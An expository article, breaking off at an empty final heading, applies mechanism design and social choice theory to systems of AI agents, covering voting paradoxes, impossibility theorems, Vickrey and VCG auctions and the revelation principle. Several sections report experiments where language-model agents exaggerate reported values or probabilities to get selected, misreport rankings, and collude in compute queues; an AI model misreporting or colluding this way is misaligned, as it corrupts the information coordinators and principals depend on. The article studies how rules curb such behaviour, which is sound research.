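# Mechanism design and social choice theory for systems of many AI agents

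## What it means to steer a system of agents by its rules

Mechanism design is a branch of economics and game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring about a desired outcome. Most game theory instead takes the rules as given and studies what participants will do. Social choice theory, a closely related field, studies how to combine several participants' preferences into one decision, as an election does. Economists developed both fields with people and firms in mind, but the mathematics does not depend on who the participants are, so it can also be applied to AI agents. These are AI systems that choose actions or send reports in dealings with others, often on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation they act for. According to Novikov's (2026) survey of the field, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, learning AI systems have since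 2023 become both participants in mechanisms and designers of them.

Whoever sets the rules is the *designer*. An auction house cannot tell bidders what to bid, but it decides what happens to the bids. In 1960, the economist Leonid Hurwicz formalized this idea by defining a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007*, 2007). The designer influences participants only through this rule, but that influence is considerable because participants choose their messages based on what they expect each one to get them.

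### An hour of computing time

Suppose a machine has one free hour and three agents want it. Agent A values the hour at 10, B at 7 and C at 4, in a common currency, and each agent serves a different principal. The machine's operator wants to give the hour to the agent that values it most but does not know the three values, so the operator asks each agent to report its value as a number from 0 to 100. The agent that reports the highest number gets the hour, a lottery breaks ties, and nobody pays anything.

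If all three tell the truth, A wins and the hour produces a value of 10. But B gets nothing, and could have won an hour worth 7 at no cost by reporting 11. A can foresee this and report 12, and C can report 13. For each agent, reporting 100 is never worse than reporting a lower number and is sometimes better, so all three report 100 and the lottery decides. The hour is then worth (10 + 7 + 4) / 3 = 7 on average, the same as if the operator had drawn lots without asking for reports.

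The reports also no longer carry information about the agents' true values, since the operator would have received three reports of 100 even if those values had been 1, 2 and 3. Noam Nisan notes in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* (2007) that when an item goes free to whoever claims to value it most, every player benefits by exaggerating. Removing the ceiling of 100 would make things worse, because an agent could then beat any report with a larger one, so the agents would have no number to stop at.

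### The terms of the theory

An agent's *type* is its private information, usually what it values and how much. Here it is the agent's value for the hour. The *mechanism* is the full set of rules for what an agent may report, which outcome follows, and who pays what. The operator's aim is a *social choice function*, which assigns an outcome to every possible combination of types. In this example, it assigns the hour to A when the types are 10, 7 and 4, and to B when they are 3, 7 and 4. The highest number wins under both the social choice function and the mechanism, but the function takes true values as its input, while the operator has only reports.

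Economists predict what a mechanism will produce by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of messages, one per participant, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own message. A *dominant strategy* meets a stronger condition, because it is at least as good as any other strategy no matter what the other participants do. Reporting 100 is a dominant strategy in the free-hour game, which is why the game's bad outcome is easy to predict.

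An equilibrium that doesn't rest on dominant strategies can be fragile. Suppose the three agents vote by majority on whether maintenance happens on Monday or Tuesday, and all of them prefer Monday. If all three vote for Tuesday, that is still an equilibrium, because no single agent can change the result by switching. Voting for Monday remains each agent's dominant strategy, and an agent can follow it without predicting how the others will vote. Nisan's definition of *implementing* a social choice function requires only that some equilibrium produce the intended outcome. Eric Maskin's 1977 work addressed the harder problem of finding rules under which every equilibrium does.

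A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if reporting one's true type is a dominant strategy. Write tᵢ for agent i's true type, rᵢ for any other report it could make, r₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, and uᵢ for its payoff. The condition is then

uᵢ(tᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)

for every agent, every type and every combination of reports. *Incentive-compatible* is the wider term: truthful reporting is an equilibrium, either in dominant strategies or given what the agents believe about each other. (Usage varies, and Nisan treats the two words as synonyms.)

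The free-hour rule fails the condition because B gets 0 from reporting 7 and could get 7 from reporting 11. Making the winner pay what it reported also fails, because it gives agents a reason to report too little. If A reports 10, it pays 10 for an hour worth 10 and gains nothing. If B reports 7, A would do better to report 8 and keep 2. How far A should lower its report depends on its guess about B and C. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the highest losing report, removes the incentive to report too much or too little.

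Other terms describe how good an outcome is. *Welfare* is the sum of the participants' values for the outcome: 10 if A gets the hour, 7 on average under the lottery. An outcome is *Pareto efficient*, a weaker standard than maximizing welfare, if no other feasible outcome would make somebody better off without making anybody worse off. If the lottery gives the hour to C and the agents have no money, the outcome is Pareto efficient, because the only way to help A or B is to take the hour from C. If the agents can pay each other, it is no longer Pareto efficient, because A could buy the hour from C for 5, leaving C better off by 1 and A by 5. With money available, only giving the hour to A is Pareto efficient, and that outcome also maximizes welfare.

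*Individual rationality* means that no participant expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out. The free lottery satisfies it trivially. If the operator charged each agent an entry fee of 2, C would be paying 2 for an expected value of 4/3, and its principal would not let it enter. *Budget balance* means that payments among the participants sum to zero, so no money enters or leaves the group. If A pays the operator for the hour, money leaves the group of three agents. The operator could give that money to B and C, but if their reports help set A's price, they would then have a reason to push it up. Much of the theory deals with conflicts like this, where restoring one property undermines another.

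None of these standards requires the designer to care about welfare. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences remarks that an institution can be expected to reflect the interests of whoever chooses it. An operator who wants revenue might post a price of 9 for the hour. With these three agents, that price brings in 9, but the hour goes unused whenever no agent values it at 9 or more.

### Whether AI agents exaggerate

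The argument so far assumes agents that work out what benefits them and act on it. Language-model agents, which use a text-generating model to decide what to do, often fit that description when the payoffs are visible. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran an experiment close to the computing-hour example. Six agents each offered material in answer to a web query and reported the probability that it was relevant, and a coordinator selected the top two. The experimenters held each agent's material and evidence fixed, so that only the report could change, and asked for the report under different payoffs. When agents were rewarded for being selected, the average report was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than under a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff.

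Penalising inaccuracy only partly helped. The experimenters added a Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. The rise shrank to 0.070, but 51.6% of agents still crossed the cutoff. This is because overstating by d lowers an agent's payoff by ηd² on average, where η is the weight of the score, while selection adds a fixed benefit b. An agent therefore gains from exaggerating to get selected whenever b > ηd². With η = 1, overstating by 0.1 lowers the payoff by only 0.01, and an agent just below the cutoff can overstate by even less. However large η is, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain from a small lie.

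A second setting from the same work shows how exaggeration harms the designer's results. Six specialist agents diagnosed database faults, and a coordinator escalated two of the diagnoses. An optimising program, rather than the models, chose the report that earned each agent the highest reward, so the results reflect the rules and are little evidence of how models behave unaided. With selection as the only reward, the escalated pair met the success criterion in 50% of incidents. Zhou and colleagues then introduced payments that cancelled the benefit of selection, charged each agent for the loss its selection caused the others, and scored its accuracy. Success rose to 90.7%, with the diagnoses and underlying beliefs unchanged.

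The evidence on bargaining is more mixed. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to the values they declared, so an agent could always get more by exaggerating further. In one run between two copies of Claude Opus 4.7, the true values were 1 and 80, so honest declarations would have split the tokens roughly 1 to 99. Both agents declared 80 and received 50 tokens each. Oddly, the agent with the higher value proposed this, insisting on declaring its own value truthfully and inviting the other to match it. Other models exaggerated far more, and some declared values reached the software's cap of a trillion.

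But exaggeration was far from universal. Across all the bargaining conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its value in only 11.9% of cases, which is not what a pure payoff-maximiser would do. When Zaman and colleagues added a penalty large enough to make lying a clear loss, the five reasoning models almost stopped overstating. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a low rate to begin with and barely changed. The experimenters suspect that it was not taking the penalty into account. Rules steer agents that respond to consequences, but an agent that ignores consequences may be honest or dishonest for reasons the designer cannot influence.

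### One owner or many principals

If one company owned A, B and C, it could avoid most of this by giving all three the same goal of making the hour as valuable as possible to the company. B would then gain nothing by reporting 11, since that could only move the hour from a use worth 10 to one worth 7. The agents would report truthfully to the extent that training and instructions actually gave them this goal, and the remaining problems would be ones of engineering. Mechanism design becomes necessary when the agents serve different principals and no one can set all their goals. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Agent Systems* calls it "incentive engineering" for distributed systems whose parts may not cooperate without a motive.

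Formal ownership does not determine which case applies. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that competed for cheap hours on graphics processors and could pay a fee to secure their place in the queue. Two agents could end up fast-tracking each other while the rest waited, although nobody had told them to. Each agent was sensibly pursuing its own local objective. A single firm that owned every agent in such a system would recreate the conflict between principals internally if it rewarded each agent for finishing its own jobs.

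Telling agents to be honest sometimes works. In the token-splitting game, an explicit prohibition kept overstating below 5% across the six models. But Huang and colleagues found that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often insufficient where the environment did not enforce them, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of agents that write product listings for merchants, describes instructions to be truthful as brittle across models and wordings. More basically, the designer of a system with many principals does not write the agents' instructions. In the marketplace, the merchant writes them and may prefer a flattering listing. The marketplace can instead commit to a reputation penalty triggered by customer complaints, set so that honesty becomes the merchant's best response even though the platform never observes the truth.

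In all these cases the AI systems are participants. Developers also use social choice theory to combine the preferences of many people when they train a single model. There the people are the voters and the model's behaviour is the outcome. This use has different problems, and steering a system of many agents does not depend on it.

### Money, ballots and disagreement points

The rules available to a designer fall into three families, which differ in what they need to work. The first allocates things to participants, usually with payments. Nisan explains that money measures how much an agent prefers one outcome to another, and that agents can transfer it, so the designer can charge or compensate them. Matching procedures belong to the same family but don't use money. They assign agents to partners or places based on ranked preferences, as when ten agents each rank ten time slots. Incentives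 matter just as much in matching. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that language-model agents misreported their rankings thoroughly when the procedure rewarded it, and that strategy-proof procedures worked even better on them than on people.

Bargaining protocols need a *disagreement point*, which is what each party receives if the talks fail. Suppose A and B negotiate over the hour, which is worth 10 to A and 7 to B, and payments are allowed. If the machine stands idle when they fail to agree, both get nothing, so they have the full 10 to divide. A uses the hour and pays B anything from 0 to 10. If B keeps the hour when talks fail, B will accept no less than 7, so only 3 remains to divide. Changing the default from the first rule to the second shifts several units of value from A to B without changing what either of them wants.

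Voting rules need only ballots, so they are the natural choice where payments are impossible or improper. They suit decisions that bind everyone, such as which software version a shared machine should run. They cannot settle who gets the computing hour, because each agent votes for itself and the vote is tied. A ranked ballot also does not show how strongly a voter prefers one option to the next, so an agent with a lot at stake counts the same as one that hardly cares. Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof. With three or more, an agent whose favourite has no chance may do better by voting for its second choice, and impossibility theorems show that no reasonable voting rule entirely avoids this weakness.

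## Voting rules and the impossibility theorems, 1951 to 1980

Three agents share a machine and must choose one of three maintenance plans, A, B or C. Agent 1 ranks them A, B, C. Agent 2 ranks them B, C, A, and agent 3 ranks them C, A, B. Majority voting works well for two options, so the obvious procedure is to vote on the plans in pairs. A beats B with the votes of agents 1 and 3, B beats C with the votes of agents 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of agents 2 and 3. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each agent's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

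When majority preferences among three plans form a cycle, whoever orders the votes can make any plan win by saving it for the last vote. Suppose the operator puts A against B and then the winner against C. A beats B but loses to C, so the agents end up with C. If the operator starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If the operator starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B.

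Agents that look ahead can change which plan a given order of votes elects, but the operator can still get any plan elected by choosing the order. When A meets B first, agent 1 can foresee that A would then lose to C, agent 1's least favourite plan. It does better to vote for B, which would beat C. If all three agents reason this way, that order elects B, and an operator who wants C has to start with B against C instead.

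In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe trying agenda control in a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club was to meet once and choose its aircraft fleet by majority vote. A few hundred possible fleets remained, members disagreed, and the two had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda is enough to control the decision, though they could not say how wide that range is. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978) reports that the effect was clear in experiments that severely restricted conversation among committee members. Agents that exchange only ballots are close to that condition.

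### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority voting might simply be a bad procedure. Earlier writers had studied the alternatives one at a time. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead wrote down properties that any acceptable procedure should have and asked which procedures have them. His procedures take a ranking from every agent, with ties allowed, and return a single ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

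- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure can handle every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if every agent strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no agent whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
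- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the agents rank x against y, and not on where they place some third option.

Arrow proved that when a finite number of agents choose among three or more options, no procedure for combining their rankings meets all five of his conditions. The procedure must accept any set of individual rankings (unrestricted domain), produce a complete and transitive group ranking (social ordering), rank one option above another whenever every agent does (weak Pareto), rank any two options using only the agents' rankings of those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives), and not let one agent's strict preferences always decide the group ranking (non-dictatorship). Pairwise majority voting meets all of them except social ordering, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

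The cycle also shows why the conditions conflict. Call a set of agents *decisive* if the group ranking puts one option above another whenever all members of the set do. By weak Pareto, the set of all agents is decisive. Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 together are decisive, and give the three agents the rankings from the cycle. Agents 1 and 2 both put B above C, so the group ranking must too. Wherever it places A, one agent then prevails over the other two on some pair. If the group ranking puts A above C, it agrees with agent 1 alone on that pair. Otherwise, C is at least level with A, and since B is above C, B is also above A, which is the order only agent 2 wanted.

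An agent that prevails against all the others on one pair of plans prevails on every pair. Suppose the group ranks A above C when agent 1 does and everyone else ranks C above A. By independence, this holds wherever anyone places B. Now suppose agent 1 ranks the plans A, C, B, while the others put C on top and rank A and B however they like. The group ranks A above C by assumption and C above B by unanimity, so it ranks A above B regardless of how the others rank those two. Repeating this step from pair to pair makes agent 1 a dictator. The same reasoning shows that any decisive set with more than one member contains a smaller decisive set, so we can start with the set of all agents and narrow it to a single agent.

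Dropping any one condition makes the problem solvable, but mostly in unattractive ways. The group can let one member decide everything if non-dictatorship is dropped, or adopt a fixed ranking regardless of anyone's preferences if weak Pareto is dropped (Starr and Kravitz 2009, *Salvaging Majority Rule*). Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if social ordering is weakened so that only the group's strict preferences must be transitive, every procedure that meets the other conditions gives each member of some set of agents a veto (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

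A more appealing way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to collect grades instead of rankings. If each agent grades each plan and the group orders the plans by their median grade, all five conditions hold, suitably restated for grades. This works only if the agents mean roughly the same thing by "good" and "acceptable". If their thresholds for awarding grades can differ widely, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and an impossibility theorem much like Arrow's applies.

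### Ballots as strategies

Arrow's theorem treats the agents' rankings as given. In practice, the operator sees only ballots, and an agent may have a reason to misreport its ranking.

Consider the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position on every ballot. With three plans, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, and the operator breaks ties alphabetically. Five agents vote, and all of them are honest:

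| Ballots | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents: A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two agents: B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins by 7 points to 6. Now one of the three A supporters falsely submits the ranking A, C, B. B loses a point and C gains one, so A and B tie at 6, and the alphabetical rule elects A, the agent's favourite plan.

The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the choice between A and B has flipped even though every agent still ranks A against B as before. The agent exploited this violation. When critics pointed out the weakness, the count's eighteenth-century proponent, Jean-Charles de Borda, reportedly replied that he intended his scheme only for honest people. Earlier champions of the method had recommended that voters first swear an oath to tell the truth.

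In work published in 1973 and 1975, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking from each agent and select one winner without using chance. If such a rule is strategy-proof and at least three options can win under it, then it is dictatorial, meaning that the same agent's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) restates the theorem as saying that any such rule is manipulable, dictatorial, or "restricted to no more than two possible outcomes".

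The theorem applies only when at least three options can win, so a two-way vote remains exempt even if the ballot also lists options that cannot win. It holds whether or not ballots allow ties. It does not cover rules that declare joint winners without choosing among them, but Gibbard argued that nobody can judge whether such a rule is open to manipulation without knowing how it breaks the tie. In the Borda example, the alphabetical tie-break is part of the rule. With the opposite tie-break, no A supporter could have changed the result alone, but the theorem guarantees that under some other set of preferences a single agent could gain by misreporting its own.

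Arrow's theorem is about ranking all the options, but it also bears on rules that select only one winner. Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, outlines the connection. Given a strategy-proof rule with at least three possible winners, one can compare x with y by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each agent's order between the two, and seeing which one the rule elects. Gibbard showed that these comparisons together form a group ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship. By Arrow's theorem, that ranking has a dictator, and the same agent is a dictator under the original rule.

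### Any form of ballot

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) derived the theorem about rankings as a corollary of a more general result about *game forms*, his term for mechanisms that leave nothing to chance. The participants' strategies can be rankings, grades, lists of acceptable options, or complete plans for several rounds of messages. Gibbard called a game form *straightforward* if every participant has a dominant strategy whatever its preferences. He proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one participant can force any of those outcomes by its choice of strategy.

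Grades get around Arrow's theorem but give no general protection against strategic voting. Under approval voting, for example, each agent approves as many plans as it likes, and the plan with the most approvals wins. An agent that ranks the plans A, B, C should approve only A if the close race is between A and B. If the close race is between B and C, it should approve B as well. Both ballots are consistent with its true ranking, but the agent cannot choose between them without guessing how the others will vote.

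More elaborate ballots cannot avoid the theorem about rankings. Suppose such a ballot gave every agent a dominant strategy. The operator could then ask the agents for plain rankings and have a program fill in the elaborate ballots for them. Reporting one's true ranking would be a dominant strategy in the combined system, so the theorem would apply to it. Payments can avoid the theorem because they let the designer assume in advance that every agent prefers to pay less.

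### Two options, or one dimension

The theorem does not apply when only two options can win. Majority voting is then strategy-proof and treats all agents alike. But whoever chooses the two options has great power over the result. In the cycle, an operator can make C win by removing B, A win by removing C, or B win by removing A. If the agents themselves vote on which plan to remove, they may again gain by voting strategically, because the two votes together form a procedure with three possible winners.

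A designer can also avoid the impossibility theorems by knowing something about what the agents can want. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line, each agent has a favourite point on it, and each agent likes options less the further they lie from that point in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting produces no cycle, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. For example, if five agents with such preferences must choose the length of a shared maintenance window, and their ideal lengths are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 hours, then 5 hours beats every other length in a majority vote.

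The *median rule* asks each agent for its ideal length and selects the middle report. If five agents want 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 hours, the median is 5. The agent that wants 8 gains nothing by reporting 100, because the median stays at 5. If it reports less than 5, the median falls to 3 or to its own report, whichever is higher, which is further from what it wants. If the rule averaged the reports instead, an agent could gain by misreporting. Honest reports average 5.4 hours, but the agent that wants 9 could get exactly 9 by reporting 27.

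In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) identified all the strategy-proof rules that ask only for each agent's favourite point, treat all agents alike, and never choose an outcome that everyone would want to change. They are exactly the rules that add some fixed ballots to the real ones and take the median, with fewer fixed ballots than agents. Economists call the fixed ballots *phantom voters*. If the operator adds four phantoms at 4 hours to the five agents above, the ordered ballots are 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 8, 9, and the outcome is 4. It stays at 4 unless all five agents want a longer window or all five want a shorter one. With four phantoms at zero, the outcome is always the shortest request. A designer can therefore build in caution or a strong default without giving any agent a reason to misreport.

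This works only if the agents' true preferences are single-peaked. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, observe that the designer could reject every ballot that isn't single-peaked, but that this would just force voters whose true preferences are not single-peaked to misreport them. The preferences in the cycle at the start of the section are not single-peaked under any ordering of the plans, because each plan is somebody's last choice, and single-peaked voters never rank the middle of three options last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study with evidence that deliberation sometimes helps people converge on a common dimension.

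Decisions with more than one dimension are harder because there is generally no median agent, for example when the agents must settle both the length of the maintenance window and its start time. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, describe strategy-proof rules for several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that what an agent wants on one dimension doesn't depend on the outcome on another. Separability is a strong assumption for a maintenance window, since an agent may accept a long one at night but only a short one by day. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome is unbeatable if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. This makes the outcome stable, but an operator who computed the mean from the agents' reports would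 face the same exaggeration as in the one-dimensional case.

### Lotteries

Another way to make a voting rule strategy-proof is to use chance. The simplest method, *random dictatorship*, draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. An agent's ballot matters only if the operator draws it, and in that case the agent wants its true favourite at the top. With the five agents of the Borda example, A wins with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A second strategy-proof method collects the ballots, draws two options at random, and chooses the one that the majority of ballots rank higher.

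Gibbard showed that few other kinds of procedure are strategy-proof, meaning that an agent maximises its expected payoff by voting honestly, for every set of numerical values that fits its ranking. With ranked ballots that contain no ties, every strategy-proof procedure is a lottery over simpler ones, in each of which either only one agent's ballot has any influence or only two fixed options can win. When there are three or more options, a strategy-proof procedure that never selects an option everyone likes less than some other one must be random dictatorship, possibly with unequal chances for the agents. The random-pair method can select such an option because it may draw two plans that all the agents consider worse than a third.

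Random dictatorship is also wasteful, because it can produce a lottery that every agent would trade for another. Suppose one agent values A at 10, a compromise M at 9 and C at 0, while another values C at 10, M at 9 and A at 0. Drawing a ballot at random gives each an expected value of 5. Both would rather have M for certain, but M never wins because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard proved that, with at least three options, the only strategy-proof procedures that always avoid this waste are outright dictatorships.

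Gibbard regarded all these mixtures as "grossly defective" ways to make community decisions, while Conitzer and Walsh call some of them "perhaps not entirely unreasonable". How bad they are probably depends on the stakes. Picking one ballot at random is hard to defend for a single irreversible decision, but over a long series of small, separate decisions it gives each agent its favourite outcome at least its proportional share of the time.

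### How much manipulation to expect

In the impossibility theorems, a voting rule counts as manipulable if one agent could gain by misreporting its preferences under even one combination of preferences. The theorems don't show whether such combinations are common. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight voting rules and found real differences in their vulnerability to manipulation. The Hare rule, also known as instant-runoff voting, was the least vulnerable. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots to their next choices.

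The theorems also do not imply that a voter can easily find a false ballot that benefits it. Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, point out that a successful manipulator normally has to know its own preferences, how the rule works and the preferences of all the other voters. These conditions are hard to meet in a national election but much easier for five software agents that can see one another's ballots. Even then, computing the best false ballot is hard under some rules, and whether language models attempt it is an empirical question.

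Researchers disagree more about whether manipulation does harm. Conitzer and Walsh worry that a widely liked option may lose merely because everyone expects it to, that well-informed voters gain influence over the rest, and that voters waste effort on strategy. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is unequal information. They also distinguish sincere from insincere manipulation. A supporter of Ralph Nader who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election did want Gore to win, given the realistic choices, whereas the Borda manipulator who ranked C above B did not want C to beat B. They argue that the possibility of manipulation can even be a virtue, because it gives people a reason to understand democratic procedures and learn about each other. That defence is much weaker when the voters are programs, and the wasted effort is still a problem.

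The Borda example can support either side. When a single A supporter misreports, A wins, which is hard to call a bad result because A would have beaten each of the other plans in a straight majority vote. But suppose all three A supporters move B to last place, and the two B supporters, seeing that B can no longer win, put C first to stop A. C then wins with 7 points to A's 6, although all five agents prefer B to C.

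## Auctions, payments and matching, 1961 to 1982

Between 1961 and 1982, economists worked out what a designer can achieve by using payments and assuming that every agent prefers to pay less. They also studied settings without money, where it helps to assume instead that each agent cares only about what it receives.

### The second-price auction

Agents A, B and C value the hour of computing time at 10, 7 and 4. They have reason to misreport these values if the hour is free or if the winner pays its own bid. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey proposed a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their true values, A wins and pays 7.

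We can show that honest bidding is a dominant strategy by comparing any agent's value, v, with the highest bid among the others, p.

- If v is above p, an honest bid wins and earns v − p. Any other bid above p earns the same, because the price is still p. A bid below p loses the hour and the gain.
- If v is below p, an honest bid loses and earns 0. Any other bid below p also earns 0, while a bid above p wins the hour at a price higher than its value.
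- If v equals p, the agent earns 0 whether it wins or loses.

If the agent bids exactly p, the tie-break decides whether it wins, and neither outcome is better for the agent than what an honest bid would get. So an honest bid is at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. The agent's bid determines whether it wins, but not the price. If the winner paid the third-highest bid instead, honest bidding would no longer always be best, because B could bid 11 and get an hour worth 7 for a price of 4.

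Vickrey compared his second-price rule with the usual sealed-bid auction, in which winners pay their own bids. If N bidders draw their values uniformly and independently from the range 0 to 1, each should bid (N − 1)/N of its value in the usual auction, or two thirds with three bidders. The average price is (N − 1)/(N + 1) under both rules, so the seller loses nothing on average by switching. But bidders in the usual auction have to estimate how many rivals they face and what those rivals will bid. When bidders differ in their prospects or make mistakes, the item can go to a bidder who doesn't value it most. Under Vickrey's rule, a bidder only has to work out what the item is worth to itself, which he considered a large advantage.

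The proof assumes that the agent knows v. Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) separated uncertainty about the others' tastes from uncertainty about the item's quality. When quality is uncertain, an agent bidding for a dataset might lower its own value on learning that better-informed agents had bid very little. The proof also assumes an honest seller, since a dishonest one who sees A's bid of 10 could invent a rival bid of 9.9 to raise the price. Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party certify the bids. An open auction with a rising price avoids part of this problem and leads to the same result. The best strategy in an open auction, staying in until the price reaches one's value, is also easier to recognise. Economists now call this property obvious strategy-proofness.

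### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

The price of 7 is also the loss that A causes the others, because B would have used the hour if A had stayed away. Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 applied this idea to collective decisions of almost any kind, and the result is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*. Each agent reports a value for every possible outcome, and the mechanism selects the outcome x* with the highest reported total. Writing v̂ⱼ(x) for agent j's reported value of outcome x, agent i pays

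pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*).

The first term is the most the others could have had without agent i, and the second is what they actually get. *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2006) gives a short proof that honest reporting is a dominant strategy. Agent i's payoff is its true value for x*, plus the others' reported values for x*, minus the first term. Its report can't affect the first term, and an honest report makes the mechanism maximise the rest of the payoff, so no other report can do better.

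Suppose an operator has two time slots, A and B. Agent 1 values the pair at 10 and either slot alone at 0. Agent 2 values slot A at 8, and agent 3 values slot B at 8. Giving A to agent 2 and B to agent 3 yields the highest total value, 16, so they win. Without agent 2, the best option would be to give both slots to agent 1, for a value of 10. With agent 2 present, agent 3 gets a value of 8 and agent 1 gets nothing. Agent 2 therefore pays the difference, 10 − 8 = 2, and by the same calculation so does agent 3.

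If the values of agents 2 and 3 are lowered to 4 each and everyone bids honestly, agent 1 wins, because 10 exceeds 8, and pays 8. But if agents 2 and 3 both bid 11, they win with a reported total of 22. Without agent 2, agent 3 would still win slot B, and the others' total reported value would be 11, the same as when agent 2 is present. Agent 2 therefore pays 11 − 11 = 0, and so does agent 3. Either bid of 11 beats agent 1's 10 by itself, so removing just one of the two agents would not let agent 1 win. Welfare falls from 10 to 8, and the operator's revenue falls from 8 to 0.

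This is consistent with the proof, which only rules out gains by an agent that misreports alone. If agent 2 bids 11 while agent 3 honestly bids 4, agent 2 wins but pays 10 − 4 = 6 for a slot worth 4, so each agent needs the other to overbid too. Once they have agreed, neither can gain by backing out, so the agreement holds without threats or contracts. An agent that can register under two names can do the same without a partner, which is known as false-name bidding.

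Even when agents bid honestly, stronger demand can reduce revenue. If agents 2 and 3 truly valued their slots at 10 rather than 8, each would pay 10 − 10 = 0, and the operator's revenue would fall from 4 to zero. Ausubel and Milgrom think such low revenues rule out the mechanism for most practical purposes. They add that complexity can't fully explain why it is rarely used, since buyers have used other auctions for packages of items, including for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

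All these problems disappear if every agent regards the items as substitutes. Suppose agent 1 would now pay 5 for either slot and 10 for both. If agents 2 and 3 each bid 11, agent 2 pays (11 + 5) − 11 = 5 for a slot worth 4, so they lose money by colluding. But if even one agent needs a package, the problems return for some values of the other agents. AI agents often need packages, because a job may require memory, processors and a network connection at the same time.

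### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* greatly narrows the search for a mechanism that might avoid these weaknesses. Whatever a designer can achieve in an equilibrium of any mechanism, including one with several rounds or unusual messages, the designer can also achieve with a mechanism that asks agents for their types and makes honest answers an equilibrium.

The proof generalises the idea of a program that fills in elaborate ballots for voters. It starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it, in which agent i with type tᵢ plays the strategy sᵢ(tᵢ). A new mechanism asks each agent for its type, plays the equilibrium strategy for that type on the agent's behalf, and carries out the result. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as before. If agent i could gain by reporting r instead of tᵢ, it could also have gained by playing sᵢ(r) in the original mechanism,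 which is impossible because sᵢ(tᵢ) was its best strategy there. Myerson describes such a deviation in the original mechanism as an agent "lying to himself".

For example, three bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 each bid two thirds of their value when the winner pays its own bid. An equivalent auction with honest reporting asks the bidders for their values, gives the item to the one with the highest report, and charges it two thirds of that report. An agent has no reason to report less than its value, because the pricing rule already makes the reduction it would have made in its own bid.

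The example also shows what the principle assumes. The operator has to know the agents' strategies, which here depend on the number of bidders and on their beliefs about one another. If the original strategies are dominant, beliefs don't matter, but the operator still has to compute the strategies. The agents must be able to state their full types, which is hard when there are many packages, and 20 slots can form more than a million. They must also trust the operator to use the reports only as announced, since an operator that learned A's value of 10 could charge it 9.9 next time. The principle guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium of the new mechanism, but the mechanism may have others.

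Novikov dates the revelation principle to work from 1973 to 1979 and matches it with the "fair play principle" that the control theorist V.N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969. The two research traditions did not cite each other at the time. The principle is mainly useful to theorists for proving impossibility, because they can show that no mechanism reaches a goal by showing that no mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium does.

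### Where the money goes

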